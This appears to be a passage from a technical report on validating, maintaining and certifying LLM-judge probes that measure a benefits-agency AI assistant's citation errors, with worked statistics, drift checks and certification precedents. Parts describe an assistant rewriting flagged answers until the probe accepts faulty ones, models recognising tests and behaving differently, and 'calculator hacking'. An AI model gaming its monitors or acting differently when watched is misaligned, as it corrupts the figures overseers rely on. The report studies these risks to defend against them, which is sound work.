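Validation should also test how the judge handles faults in the material it receives. If the agency wanted to catch outdated leaflets, it could give the judge a record of which documents had replaced which. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested four judges with such a record. When it was correct, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer of the replaced documents those entries covered than they did from the texts alone, usually without comment. Warning the judges that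 the record was incomplete restored most of the lost performance in three of the four, but also brought back their false alarms. A test with a complete record would not have revealed the problem, so a provider should include records as patchy as the agency's real ones.

### How accurate LLM judges are on citations

Leung and colleagues tested eight judges on a task similar to the benefits probe's. They generated a long report on 25 subjects, including beekeeping and black holes, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims, using 19 kinds of edit. Pairing each claim with the web page it cited gave 624 pairs. Each judge made 1,248 decisions, two per pair, on whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

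Six language models and one human reviewer produced the correct labels. The reviewer checked every decision and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. On the disputed decisions about factual support, each model matched the reviewer's final label only 43–67% of the time.

The judges caught about 86% of the subtlest planted errors and nearly 100% of the most blatant. But they also wrongly rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the citations supported, depending on the judge (a specificity of 53–82%). The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences between the eight judges' overall scores on factual support were within the margin of error.

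Even at the best of these specificities, the judge would wrongly flag 18% of the benefits agency's acceptable answers. That would produce about 18,000 false alarms a month, compared with at most 1,200 true ones.

The agency's judge might do better, since it reads one short paragraph of official guidance rather than a whole web page. The test used only one report, which was full of deliberate errors, and only about 115 of the test's pairs were supported, so each specificity is uncertain by several points. Two of the eight judges had also helped produce the labels. Still, 95% is well above any result in this test, and a provider that claims it should be able to show the cases behind the figure.

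The same problem affects published figures about AI systems. Onweller and colleagues checked the citations that 14 models gave when answering 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported the claims only 39–77% of the time. An LLM judge decided whether each page supported the claim. The team reviewed 50–100 of the judge's decisions by hand but published no error rates.

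Suppose a judge catches 95% of bad citations and wrongly rejects 30% of good ones. A measured support rate of 48%, roughly what GPT-5.4 scored, would correspond to a true rate of about 66%. Working links clearly don't guarantee supported claims, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the existence of a gap between them.

### Testing on unseen cases and choosing the cut-off

Once the rubric is final, the provider runs the probe on the locked test cases. In the example, the probe flags 270 of the 300 unsupported answers and 50 of the 1,000 supported ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95. If the provider then rewrites the rubric to fix the mistakes it has seen, it needs new test cases, because the old ones no longer test the probe on unfamiliar answers.

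An activation probe needs a stricter test, because it may have learned patterns specific to its training examples. The provider could train it on questions about housing and pensions, then test it on questions about disability.

The source of the labels also matters. *FACTUM* (2026), which detects unsupported citations from a trace of how the model generated its text, used an LLM judge to produce its labels. Two people checked 100 of the judgements and agreed with the judge at an average κ of 0.68. A detector tested against such labels scores higher when it reproduces the judge's mistakes.

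If the judge returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the paragraph supports the claim, the provider must choose a cut-off below which the probe flags the answer. The provider should choose it using the development cases, because picking the cut-off that looks best on the test cases would overstate the probe's performance. The table shows how the probe would handle 2,000 answers, 70 of them faulty, at three possible cut-offs.

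| The probe flags scores below | Sensitivity | Specificity | Total flags | Faulty answers missed | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 97% | 88% | 300 | 2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 95% | 160 | 7 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 99% | 72 | 18 | 73% |

If caseworkers had time to review every flag, they might prefer a cut-off of 0.7, because the probe would then miss almost no faults. For estimating a monthly rate, 0.3 would be the best of the three cut-offs because of the correction for the judge's mistakes, even though the probe would miss a quarter of the faults.

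### From flags to an error rate

The provider has set the threshold at 0.5 and runs the probe on 2,000 live answers from the week after a rule change. The probe flags 160 of them, or 8%.

Let r be the true share of faulty answers. The probe flags 90% of the faulty answers and 5% of the acceptable ones, so:

0.08 = 0.90r + 0.05(1 − r)

Solving for r gives the general formula:

r = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

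r = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 = 3.5%

About 71 of the 2,000 answers are therefore faulty. The probe catches 64 of them and raises 96 false alarms, so about 40% of its flags are correct.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add a margin of error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction on a judge's results for 65,704 pairs drawn from peer reviews, after measuring the judge's sensitivity on 70 cases and its specificity on 94.

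The margin has three sources: the limited number of live answers, and the limited numbers of acceptable and faulty test cases. In the notation of the example, the standard error is:

√[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × spec(1 − spec)/a + r² × sens(1 − sens)/b ] / (sens + spec − 1)

Here f is the share flagged (0.08), n is the number of live answers (2,000), a is the number of acceptable test cases (1,000) and b is the number of faulty ones (300). The three terms under the root are about 0.0000368, 0.0000442 and 0.0000004. The standard error is 1.06 percentage points, and going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives an approximate 95% interval of 1.4% to 5.6%.

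An estimate of 3.5% is over the 3% limit at which the agency has promised to withdraw this version of the assistant, but the evidence is also consistent with a true rate of 2%. The agency should specify whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the lower end of the interval.

Even with unlimited live answers, which would eliminate the first term, the estimate would still be uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, because the specificity is estimated from 1,000 acceptable test cases. If the true specificity were 94%, the corrected rate would be 2.4%, and if it were 96%, 4.7%. Doubling the acceptable cases to 2,000 would cut the margin to about 1.1 points, while doubling the faulty ones would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues propose a method for dividing the labelling effort between the two kinds of case.

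False alarms from the many acceptable answers distort the estimate more than missed faults do, which also explains the choice of cut-off. At 0.3, the specificity is 99% and the margin with unlimited traffic falls to about 0.8 points.

The same arithmetic applies to the ordinary month, when the probe flagged 6,000 of 100,000 answers and the corrected rate was 1.2%. Even with 1,000 acceptable test cases, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 3%.

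The formula treats the labels as correct, so a few wrong ones can change the estimate substantially. Suppose ten of the 1,000 "supported" answers were really unsupported, and the probe correctly flagged nine of them. Correcting those ten labels would raise the estimate from 3.5% to 4.5%. The estimate also depends on which faults are used to measure sensitivity. Using the 80% sensitivity on real faults instead of the overall 90% would raise the original 3.5% to 4.0%. The 95% interval doesn't account for either kind of error.

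The formula can give an impossible corrected rate below zero, for example if the probe flagged only 4% of answers when false alarms alone should make it flag 5%. The audit of AI recommenders got negative rates in three of four cases where it estimated specificity from three labels. The study of peer reviews sets such results to zero. The formula also can't recover the true rate when the probe flags nothing, as happened with the batch of food orders that had 23 defects. The provider should publish the raw count and the interval beside the corrected figure, so that readers don't assume a reported zero means the true rate is zero.

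### Reporting results by subgroup

A probe's overall specificity can hide large differences between kinds of question. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 acceptable test answers concern one benefit and 100 concern several. If the probe wrongly flags 27 of the first group (3%) and 23 of the second (23%), its overall specificity is still 95%.

This does no harm while live traffic has the same mix. But after a rule change, the share of answers about several benefits might rise from 10% to 30%. If 3.5% of all answers were still faulty, the probe would flag nearly 12% of all answers, and the usual correction would give an estimated error rate of 8%. The agency would then withdraw an assistant whose error rate had not changed.

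Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays accurate when the mix of cases changes, which seems to contradict this example. Their result requires the judge's error rates to depend only on whether an answer is right, not on its subject or the system that wrote it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested how well that assumption holds by measuring Youden's J, the quantity the correction divides by. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. One judge, marking one model's answers, had a J of 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology. When it marked another model's biology answers, its J was 0.53.

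With a J of 0.18, any error in the flag rate grows more than fivefold in the corrected rate. Fiedler also found a case in which using one set of error rates for two models confidently ranked the worse model above the better one. The benefits provider therefore shouldn't borrow error rates from another agency's assistant, even if the judge and rubric are the same.

The remedy is to correct each group separately and then weight the results by each group's share of live use. This requires enough cases in each group. With only 100 acceptable test answers about several benefits, the corrected rate would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The provider should choose a few groups in advance, such as questions about several benefits and questions in a second language, and collect extra cases for them.

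### When hand-checking is better

Caseworkers labelled 1,300 cases to validate the probe. If they had instead labelled 1,300 answers drawn at random from the trial week, they would have found about 46 faulty ones. The margin of error would have been about 1 percentage point either way, half the probe's margin, and they would not have needed a judge or a correction.

This is typical of rare faults. To measure the ordinary month's 1.2% to within half a point, the agency would need to check about 1,800 randomly chosen answers by hand. With a probe of 95% specificity, it would need more than 11,000 answers labelled acceptable. Lee and colleagues also found that which method is more reliable depends on the true rate and the judge's accuracy.

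The judge and a hand-labelled random sample can also be used together. PPI++, which Fiedler found more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when judges are weak, starts from the error rate in the sample and adjusts it according to how often the judge flags items in the sample and in the rest of the traffic. In the example, this would cut the margin from 1 point to about 0.8.

A probe helps caseworkers find faulty answers efficiently. A caseworker who reads the 160 flagged answers will find about 64 faulty ones, compared with about six in 160 random answers. A probe also measures changes in the rate of faulty answers much better than the rate itself. If the specificity estimate is slightly wrong, it is wrong by the same amount every month, so most of the error cancels when the agency compares two months. With 100,000 answers in each month, the agency could detect a change of about a quarter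 of a percentage point.

Correcting the measured rate for the judge's errors works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. If its specificity fell from 95% to 94% without anyone noticing, the corrected rate would double from 1.2% to 2.4%, even though the assistant had not changed. The agency should therefore use a hand-labelled random sample to establish the rate, and use the probe to track changes between samples.

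## Keeping a probe valid in service

Drift is a change in the assistant, its traffic or the probe that means the earlier validation results no longer apply. Those results include the error rates that the benefits provider uses to correct each monthly figure. Drift produces no error message, and practitioners find it hard to catch. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how to detect when a model becomes "stale", and Rao and colleagues list drift among the barriers to monitoring.

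### Four things that change

| What changes | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant, such as a new model or new instructions | The share of flagged answers moves after a release | Version log, then fresh human labels on the new version's answers |
| Claimants' questions | The mix of subjects shifts, and flags pile up in one subject | Fresh labels on flagged and unflagged answers, sorted by subject |
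| The guidance | Flags jump on answers that cite one document, or nothing visible happens | Version log, and a comparison of each cited paragraph with the guidance in force that day |
| The probe | The judge gives new verdicts on old cases | Fixed control cases, and the old and new probes side by side |

The version log is a dated list of changes to the assistant, the guidance, the rubric, the judge, the cut-off and the redaction software. If flags jump on the day a new leaflet goes online, the provider can check the leaflet first. But the log contains only the changes somebody knew about and wrote down, and a vendor may alter its model without telling the agency.

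Changes to the guidance can be the hardest to notice. Suppose the agency updates its website but not the copy that the assistant searches. The assistant quotes the outdated paragraph, and the judge can't detect the error because it was given the same paragraph, so the answer passes. A simple program that compares the website with the copy would find the difference.

Checking the probe only when the vendor ships a new model can miss changes between releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. The rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Updates to the system's instructions may explain some of this variation, but the agency's assistant will also get such updates.

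### A probe that gets worse while the assistant stays the same

Suppose the true share of faulty answers stays at 3.5% for several months after the rule change. The agency applies its 3% limit to the lower end of the interval, so the assistant is still in service. Then the probe's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.92, and nobody notices. The probe now flags 90% of the faulty answers and 8% of the acceptable ones:

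0.90 × 0.035 + 0.08 × 0.965 = 10.9%

The provider still corrects with the old specificity:

(0.109 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 6.9%

With 100,000 answers in the month, the 95% interval runs from about 5.4% to 8.4%. The whole interval is above the limit, so the agency withdraws an assistant that is no worse than before. The interval doesn't prevent this mistake because it allows for uncertainty about the specificity at validation but not for a later change in specificity.

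New labels on the flagged answers can show whether the system or the probe got worse. About 57% of the flags would be correct if 6.9% of answers are in fact faulty and the probe works as before, but only about 29% if the probe is raising more false alarms.

The provider draws 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged answers at random, mixes them and sends the agency the reference numbers. Caseworkers look up the conversations and label them without knowing the verdicts. They find 58 faulty answers among the flagged ones (29%) and 4 among the unflagged ones (0.4%). Scaled up to the whole month, this gives:

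| | Faulty | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,150 | 7,720 | 10,870 |
| Unflagged | 360 | 88,770 | 89,130 |
| Total | 3,510 | 96,490 | 100,000 |

The true rate is therefore still about 3.5%, give or take 0.8 points. Specificity is 88,770 out of 96,490, or 92%, with a margin of about 0.7 points, which rules out the earlier figure of 95%.

The unflagged answers matter because they contain the faults the probe missed. If caseworkers checked only flagged answers, sensitivity could collapse without anyone noticing. Even 1,000 unflagged answers give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. The estimate of 90% depends on just four faulty answers, and the true value could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

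The labels also help to find the cause. Of the 142 false alarms in the sample, 102 are answers to questions about several benefits. The judge still wrongly flags 23% of acceptable answers to these questions and 3% of other acceptable answers, but answers about several benefits have risen from 10% to 25% of all acceptable answers as claimants have asked more complicated questions. Neither the judge nor the assistant has changed, so the provider can fix the figure by correcting each group separately.

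In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of drift, in which a fixed judge loses agreement with people because the cases change. They repeatedly tuned judges' prompts on human ratings and ran the judges on a stream of online-shopping conversations. Partway through, they abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations. Right after the change, all twelve tuning set-ups lost some of their advantage over the original prompt. Further tuning restored an advantage, but usually a smaller one than before.

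In the same experiments, tuning the judge in response to recent errors matched or beat tuning it on a fixed schedule in seven of eight settings. That result depends on having an immediate, correct human rating for every case, which the agency will never have. When the judge is used as a measurement probe, the provider also has to validate it again after each tuning, because the tuned judge is a new instrument.

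Netflix collects fresh labels every week for the judge that checks its automatically written film and series recommendations. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of about 300 texts. The sample includes texts that passed at once, texts that passed after revision and texts that the system dropped, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people label each text, and the majority decides.

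The company raises an alert if the judge's agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. This threshold allows for weeks when the cases are hard, but careless raters would also widen the allowed gap. No alert went off during a five-week trial, so the automatic response has been tested only offline. The weekly reading was still useful because reviewers found confusing texts that met every criterion.

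### Control cases and false alarms about the judge

If the false alarms had been spread over all subjects, a change in the judge would have been the most likely cause. To check the judge, the provider reruns fixed control cases with trusted labels. These can be the 1,000 acceptable and 300 faulty answers from validation, as long as the provider never tunes the judge on them. Each case includes its own paragraph of guidance, so new questions and new leaflets can't affect the result. If the judge still flags about 50 of the 1,000 acceptable answers, it probably hasn't changed, but 80 flags would show that it has.

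Li (2026) tested this idea in *Who Drifted* by secretly replacing one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with another, Gemini 3.5 Flash, partway through a stream of 1,200 items. The new judge was more lenient by at most 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 control cases, one re-scored for every five items, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. It typically needed about 500 items. With 50 control cases, one re-scored for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

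Frequent checking also causes more false alarms. Li repeated a standard test after every new control score, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. On one dataset, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a bet that the judge has become harsher. The provider starts with a stake of 1 and, after each control case, multiplies it by

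1 + λ(q − g)

Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, q is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, which the provider sets using only earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most one in 40, however often anyone checks it. A second bet, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%. If q is 0.5, λ is 1 and every gap drops to 0.4, the stake grows by 10% with each case and passes 40 after 39 cases.

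Control cases can miss a change in the judge. Li pools all topics, so a change that affected only disability questions would be harder to catch. The labels can also go out of date if the standard changes, for instance if the ombudsman decides that leaving out the 13-week limit now counts as a fault. The judge's verdicts would then differ from the labels because the labels are old.

### Replacing the judge

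The provider will eventually want a better judge. It should then run the old and new judges on the same answers for a month, before it deletes the text of those answers.

Suppose the old judge flags 7,975 of 100,000 answers and the new one flags 5,975. The assistant has not changed, so the drop comes entirely from the judge. If the provider kept using the old judge's error rates to correct the count, the corrected figure would fall from 3.5% to 1.1%, and the agency could report a large improvement that had not happened.

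The two judges disagree on only 4,000 answers. The old judge alone flags 3,000 of these, and the new judge alone flags the other 1,000. Caseworkers label 200 answers from each group. They find 20 faulty answers in the sample flagged by the old judge, so the new judge misses about 300 faults that the old one caught and avoids about 2,700 false alarms. They find 60 in the sample flagged by the new judge, so it catches about 300 faults that the old one missed and adds about 700 false alarms. Sensitivity is unchanged, and specificity has risen from 95% to about 97%.

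This takes only 400 labels, but it measures only the difference between the judges, not the accuracy of either. A fault that both miss never appears among the disagreements, so the new judge still has to be tested on the reference set.

### When the reading becomes a target

NIST's slides list a plan to turn its probes into "dynamic verifiers", which would let the research agent correct the problems the probes find. The agent's reports may well improve, but the probes would no longer be an independent measure. The same would happen if the benefits agency had its own copy of the judge.

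Suppose the benefits assistant rewrites every flagged answer until the probe passes it. Of 3,500 faulty answers in a month, the probe catches 3,150. Rewriting repairs 2,100 of these, while the other 1,050 are still wrong but worded so that the probe accepts them. Adding the 350 that the probe missed leaves 1,400 faulty answers. Claimants are much better off, because the error rate has fallen from 3.5% to 1.4%. But the probe now flags nothing, so the correction gives an impossible error rate of −5.9%.

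Netflix's system already has a loop like this. If the judge rejects a text, the system adds the judge's reason to the writing model's prompt and tries again, up to three times. In a test on 1,000 texts, the share that passed rose with every extra attempt. Because the same judge decided what passed, the test can't show how much of the rise was real improvement. The weekly human labels include texts that passed after revision, so they can be used to measure this.

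One remedy is for the provider to withhold a second probe and never share its results with the assistant or the people who work on it. The assistant can use the first probe without limit, while the ombudsman gets her figure from the second.

If the held-back probe uses a similar judge, it is likely to miss many of the remaining faults, because the first judge has already missed them. If it catches only half of the 1,400 faults, and the provider corrects for the usual 90% sensitivity, the published rate will be about 0.7%, half the true rate. Kong and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness at Netflix, where the judge and the model that checks its reasoning belong to the same family and probably share some errors. The benefits provider should build the held-back probe on a different model and measure its sensitivity on answers that passed the first probe.

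Publication also lets the agency change the assistant, wait for the next monthly figure and keep whatever lowered it. This is slow with only twelve figures a year, but separate figures for every subject and version would speed it up. The ombudsman therefore still needs an occasional hand-labelled random sample to check the probe.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system that notices it is being tested may behave better than usual. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time. Among the commercial models, the newest in each company's family scored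 highest.

This measures ability, because the researchers asked the question outright. A model in ordinary use might never consider it, or might do so and act no differently. The experiment on o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI is better evidence that behaviour can change. Some developers look for signs of recognition by counting how often a model writes that it is being tested, both in evaluations and in real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this method and warns that a model that never writes this may still be aware that it is being tested.

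Readings from ordinary traffic largely avoid the problem. A probe that reads copies of conversations adds nothing to them, so the assistant receives the same text whether or not the probe is running. Even if the model mistakes a real claimant for a tester and takes extra care, the reading is still accurate, because it describes the answer the claimant got.

Live readings also catch problems that realistic tests miss for reasons other than test recognition. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict a new model's misbehaviour before release by replaying the openings of real conversations with it. The model showed far fewer signs of recognising a test than in traditional evaluations, and most predictions were reasonably close. But for one kind of cheating, "calculator hacking", they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences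 between the simulated environment and the real one.

The ombudsman can use the live figure to check her own 200 monthly test questions. If 3.5% of live answers are faulty, she should find about seven faults, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a thousand. Finding none would suggest that the assistant answers her differently from claimants, or that her questions are too easy. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion of being tested that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from the surroundings. If the same tasks come up in real use, suspicion that comes from the task should arise there too and distort the comparison less. Her questions should therefore cover the same subjects as claimants' questions, in the same proportions.

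### Choosing the kindest probe

An operator can get a better figure without changing its system by trying several probes and keeping the most lenient, even if every provider is honest. Suppose the assistant's true rate is 3.5% and five providers each measure it, each with an uncertainty of 1.5 points either way because of its reference set. The lowest of the five figures will be about 2.6% on average, comfortably under the agency's limit.

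The agency could also drop its probe after a month of bad results and announce that it is looking for a better one. A provider that depends on the agency for its fees has little reason to complain publicly.

Good records make both tricks visible. The ombudsman, not the agency, should keep a register of every probe that has read the assistant's traffic, including those on trial. The register should list each probe's version, start and end dates, every monthly figure and the reason for stopping. The agency should name its official probe before seeing any results and commit to it for a year. Each month the provider should send its figure to the ombudsman and the agency at the same time, so that it can't go missing later. If the agency changes providers, the old and new probes should overlap for at least two months.

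Williams and colleagues similarly fixed their predictions and grading prompts before looking at the results, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Pre-release testing has no standards for what evaluators' reports include or leave out, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions with a list of questions to answer publicly. In one such disclosure, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model and that it received four. For probes, a register would allow the same kind of comparison between the monitoring the agency promised and the monitoring that took place.

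The register includes only reported trials, so an agency could privately run several probes on saved conversations and register only the one that performed best, unless contracts require providers to declare every trial.

### When to check again

Rao and colleagues leave open how often to monitor, though workshop participants asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. The values below are suggestions for the benefits probe. The provider also reruns the control cases every week, since 1,300 extra judgements cost little.

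| Response | Triggers | What the provider does | What it publishes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot check | Three months since the last one; the flagged share moves by half a point in a month; the mix of subjects shifts; the assistant gets a new model; important guidance changes | Has caseworkers label 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged answers | The usual figure, marked "under review" if something unexpected triggered the check |
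| Full revalidation | A year since the last one; a new judge, rubric or cut-off; new redaction software; a spot check that contradicts the validated error rates | Builds a new reference set, measures both error rates again and runs the old and new probes side by side | The old probe's figure, if its error rates still hold |
| Suspension | An unexplained change on the control cases; a leak of the rubric's wording or the test cases; missing traces; an assistant that revises its answers using this probe's verdicts | Finds the cause, then revalidates or replaces the probe | The raw count of flags and a rate from a hand-labelled random sample |

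Half a point is about twice the change that chance alone would normally produce with 100,000 answers a month. In the example, the flagged share rose from 8.0% to 10.9%, so the provider would have ordered a spot check before the agency withdrew anything. The check takes each caseworker about 40 hours, which is much less work than replacing a working assistant.

Suspending a probe's readings is separate from withdrawing the provider's certificate, which is the certifier's decision. If no figure were reported during a suspension, an agency expecting a bad month could avoid reporting it by letting some traces go missing. The hand-labelled sample should therefore continue during a suspension, at the agency's expense, and the 3% limit should apply to its result.

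## What certifying a probe provider would test

Suppose the agency's website carries the line "Monitored by a certified probe". The ombudsman can't tell from this whether the certifier examined the probe, its installation at the agency, the firm that supplies it, or the assistant it measures.

### Four objects that one certificate can confuse

Any of the four can be sound while another is faulty.

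| What the certifier examined | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The probe | The judge made few enough mistakes on prepared cases | The agency shortens the cited paragraphs before it sends them |
| The installation | Complete traces arrive, and the software turns the verdicts into the right monthly figure | The judge misreads the paragraphs |
| The provider's organisation | Competent staff follow written procedures and protect claimants' data | A well-run firm may still supply an inaccurate probe |
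| The AI system | The assistant met a standard when somebody assessed it | The probe might not detect a later decline |

An accurate probe may well show that the assistant is bad. If 10% of the assistant's answers are faulty and the probe's corrected figure is 10%, the probe should get its certificate and the agency should withdraw the assistant. An operator has an obvious reason to let the public mistake the probe's certificate for approval of the assistant.

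Existing schemes tend to assess only one thing. BSI's new assessment examines the finished application, while Singapore's programme examines the testing firm. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for certifying deployed AI systems by their effects on people. It compares ten existing instruments, from the EU's AI Act to a Swiss consumer label, and finds that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. None of the ten certifies firms that supply measuring tools either.

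A certificate for a probe provider should cover the probe, the installation and the organisation. It should leave out the assistant, because the probe is there to measure the assistant's quality.

### Which standard covers which body

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish separate standards for testing, inspection and certification bodies.

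| Standard | Kind of body | Who that would be in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The probe provider, if its monthly figure counts as a test result |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A firm that examines the probe's installation at the agency |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | The certifier that decides whether the probe service meets the requirements |
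| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of proficiency tests | The body that prepares the blind test cases |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | UKAS or a similar body, which checks that the others are competent |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | The firm that audits the agency's or the provider's internal policies for AI |

ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard that best fits a probe provider. A laboratory that follows it has to show that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty of its results and, where it can, compare them with other laboratories' results. Accreditation covers named tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water can't claim to be accredited for mercury. But the standard applies to laboratories of every kind and doesn't specify how accurate a citation probe has to be. Certification would need such a requirement, and nobody appears to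 have written one.

Certifying the probe service under ISO/IEC 17065 would be more useful to the ombudsman than accrediting the provider as a laboratory. The certifier can require a minimum accuracy and still use the laboratory standard's requirements for staff and methods.

ISO/IEC 42006 is the only one of the six written for AI, but it covers only the firms that audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It does not cover testing laboratories or the accuracy of instruments. A probe provider could therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a fully qualified certifier even if nobody had ever counted its judge's mistakes.

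### Payment-card scanners and the prepared network

Other industries have certified measurement firms for years. The closest match to a blind test of a probe comes from the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which the major card companies founded. Its Approved Scanning Vendors (ASVs) are security firms that search merchants' internet-facing systems for weaknesses criminals could use. According to PCI SSC's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024), the council's data security standard requires a passing scan from an ASV at least once every three months.

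PCI SSC's *Become an ASV* describes how a firm qualifies. The council runs a network that resembles a typical customer's, with deliberate vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes. Before the scan, a council representative plays a client on the phone to see whether the applicant can work out which systems to scan. The applicant then scans the network remotely and submits an executive summary and a detailed report of its findings. The two talk again after the applicant submits its report.

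PCI SSC's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors* (version 3.0, 2017, since updated to 3.1) sets out the detailed rules, with separate requirements for the firm, its staff and its scanning product. The firm needs insurance, a quality manual and controls against conflicts of interest. At least two employees need relevant experience and must pass an exam. An independent laboratory tests the product, and the firm may use only products that have passed. The laboratory retests each product every year, and the test covers newly reported vulnerabilities.

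Much of this would transfer to probes, but the comparison fails in three places.

The council knows which weaknesses it put into the network, and a port is either open or closed. But people can disagree about whether a paragraph supports a sentence, so a probe's test needs several labellers and a way to challenge their labels.

A scanner also reaches every customer from outside, over the internet, whereas a probe that reads traces depends on what the agency's engineers send it. A laboratory test can't show what those engineers will send.

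The third difference is what the buyer learns. Under the 2017 rules, test results are the council's confidential information, so a merchant can see that a vendor is on the list but not how many weaknesses it missed in the test. PCI SSC's *Approved Scanning Vendors* cautions that approval indicates only that the vendor met the council's requirements. This may be enough for a merchant, but the ombudsman needs the error rates to check the monthly figure.

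### Power-plant monitors, tested as installed

Pollution monitoring at American power plants is a better guide to the installation. Under federal emission-trading programmes, monitors in a plant's chimney measure its pollution continuously, and the readings determine how many emission allowances the plant must give up.

eCFR's *Initial certification and recertification procedures*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, makes the plant's owner or operator responsible for ensuring that each system passes its certification tests before use in the Acid Rain Program. A parallel rule in the eCFR extends the tests to the software that collects and handles the data. It also requires a new certification when the owner installs a system in a location that had none before. A good record at one plant is therefore not enough at the next.

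One of the usual tests compares the monitor with a reference method, which is a separate measurement of the same gas. CustomsMobile, a website that reposts federal regulations, gives a definition of "relative accuracy" from a neighbouring part of the rules. In simplified form, it is:

relative accuracy = (average difference, ignoring its sign + confidence coefficient) / average of the reference method

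Suppose a tester takes nine paired measurements with a plant's monitor and a reference method. The reference method averages 200 parts per million, the monitor reads 8 higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6. The confidence coefficient is 2.306 × 6 / √9, or about 4.6, where 2.306 is the standard statistical multiplier for nine pairs. The relative accuracy is (8 + 4.6) / 200, or 6.3%, and lower is better. Few or scattered measurements increase the coefficient, so uncertainty counts against the plant. A certifier of probes should score providers by the same rule.

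Testers and their materials can also introduce errors. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2011 rule, *Protocol Gas Verification Program and Minimum Competency Requirements for Air Emission Testing*, revised the checks on calibration gases and the competence requirements for emission testing to make the data more accurate. *Standard Practice for Competence of Air Emission Testing Bodies*, from the American standards organisation ASTM, sets requirements for testing firms and is partly consistent with ISO/IEC 17025.

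For a citation probe, labelled test cases serve as the calibration gas, and caseworkers who label live answers serve as the reference method. Both need checking, as the mistaken label about Gemini 3 in the Cloud Security Alliance's library showed.

Gas is much easier to measure, though. A supplier can fill a bottle with a known concentration, while two careful caseworkers can disagree about a citation. Nine pairs of measurements can be enough in a chimney because the gas is present in every one. Faulty answers are rare, so a usable estimate of their rate takes far more hand-labelled cases. The regulations also make the plant's owner responsible for its own monitor, so they offer little guidance on certifying an outside firm that supplies readings.

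### Television ratings and a suspended certificate

Television ratings are the closest of the three precedents in that an outside firm produces them month after month and other people spend money based on them. The American broadcasting industry set up the Media Rating Council in the 1960s, after congressional hearings on ratings. The council accredits individual ratings services after independent accountants have audited them, and the audits continue after accreditation.

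Nielsen supplies the ratings used to price much of American television advertising. During the pandemic its staff largely stopped visiting the homes in its panel, and the company undercounted viewing. The Media Rating Council suspended the accreditation of Nielsen's national television service in September 2021 and restored it in April 2023.

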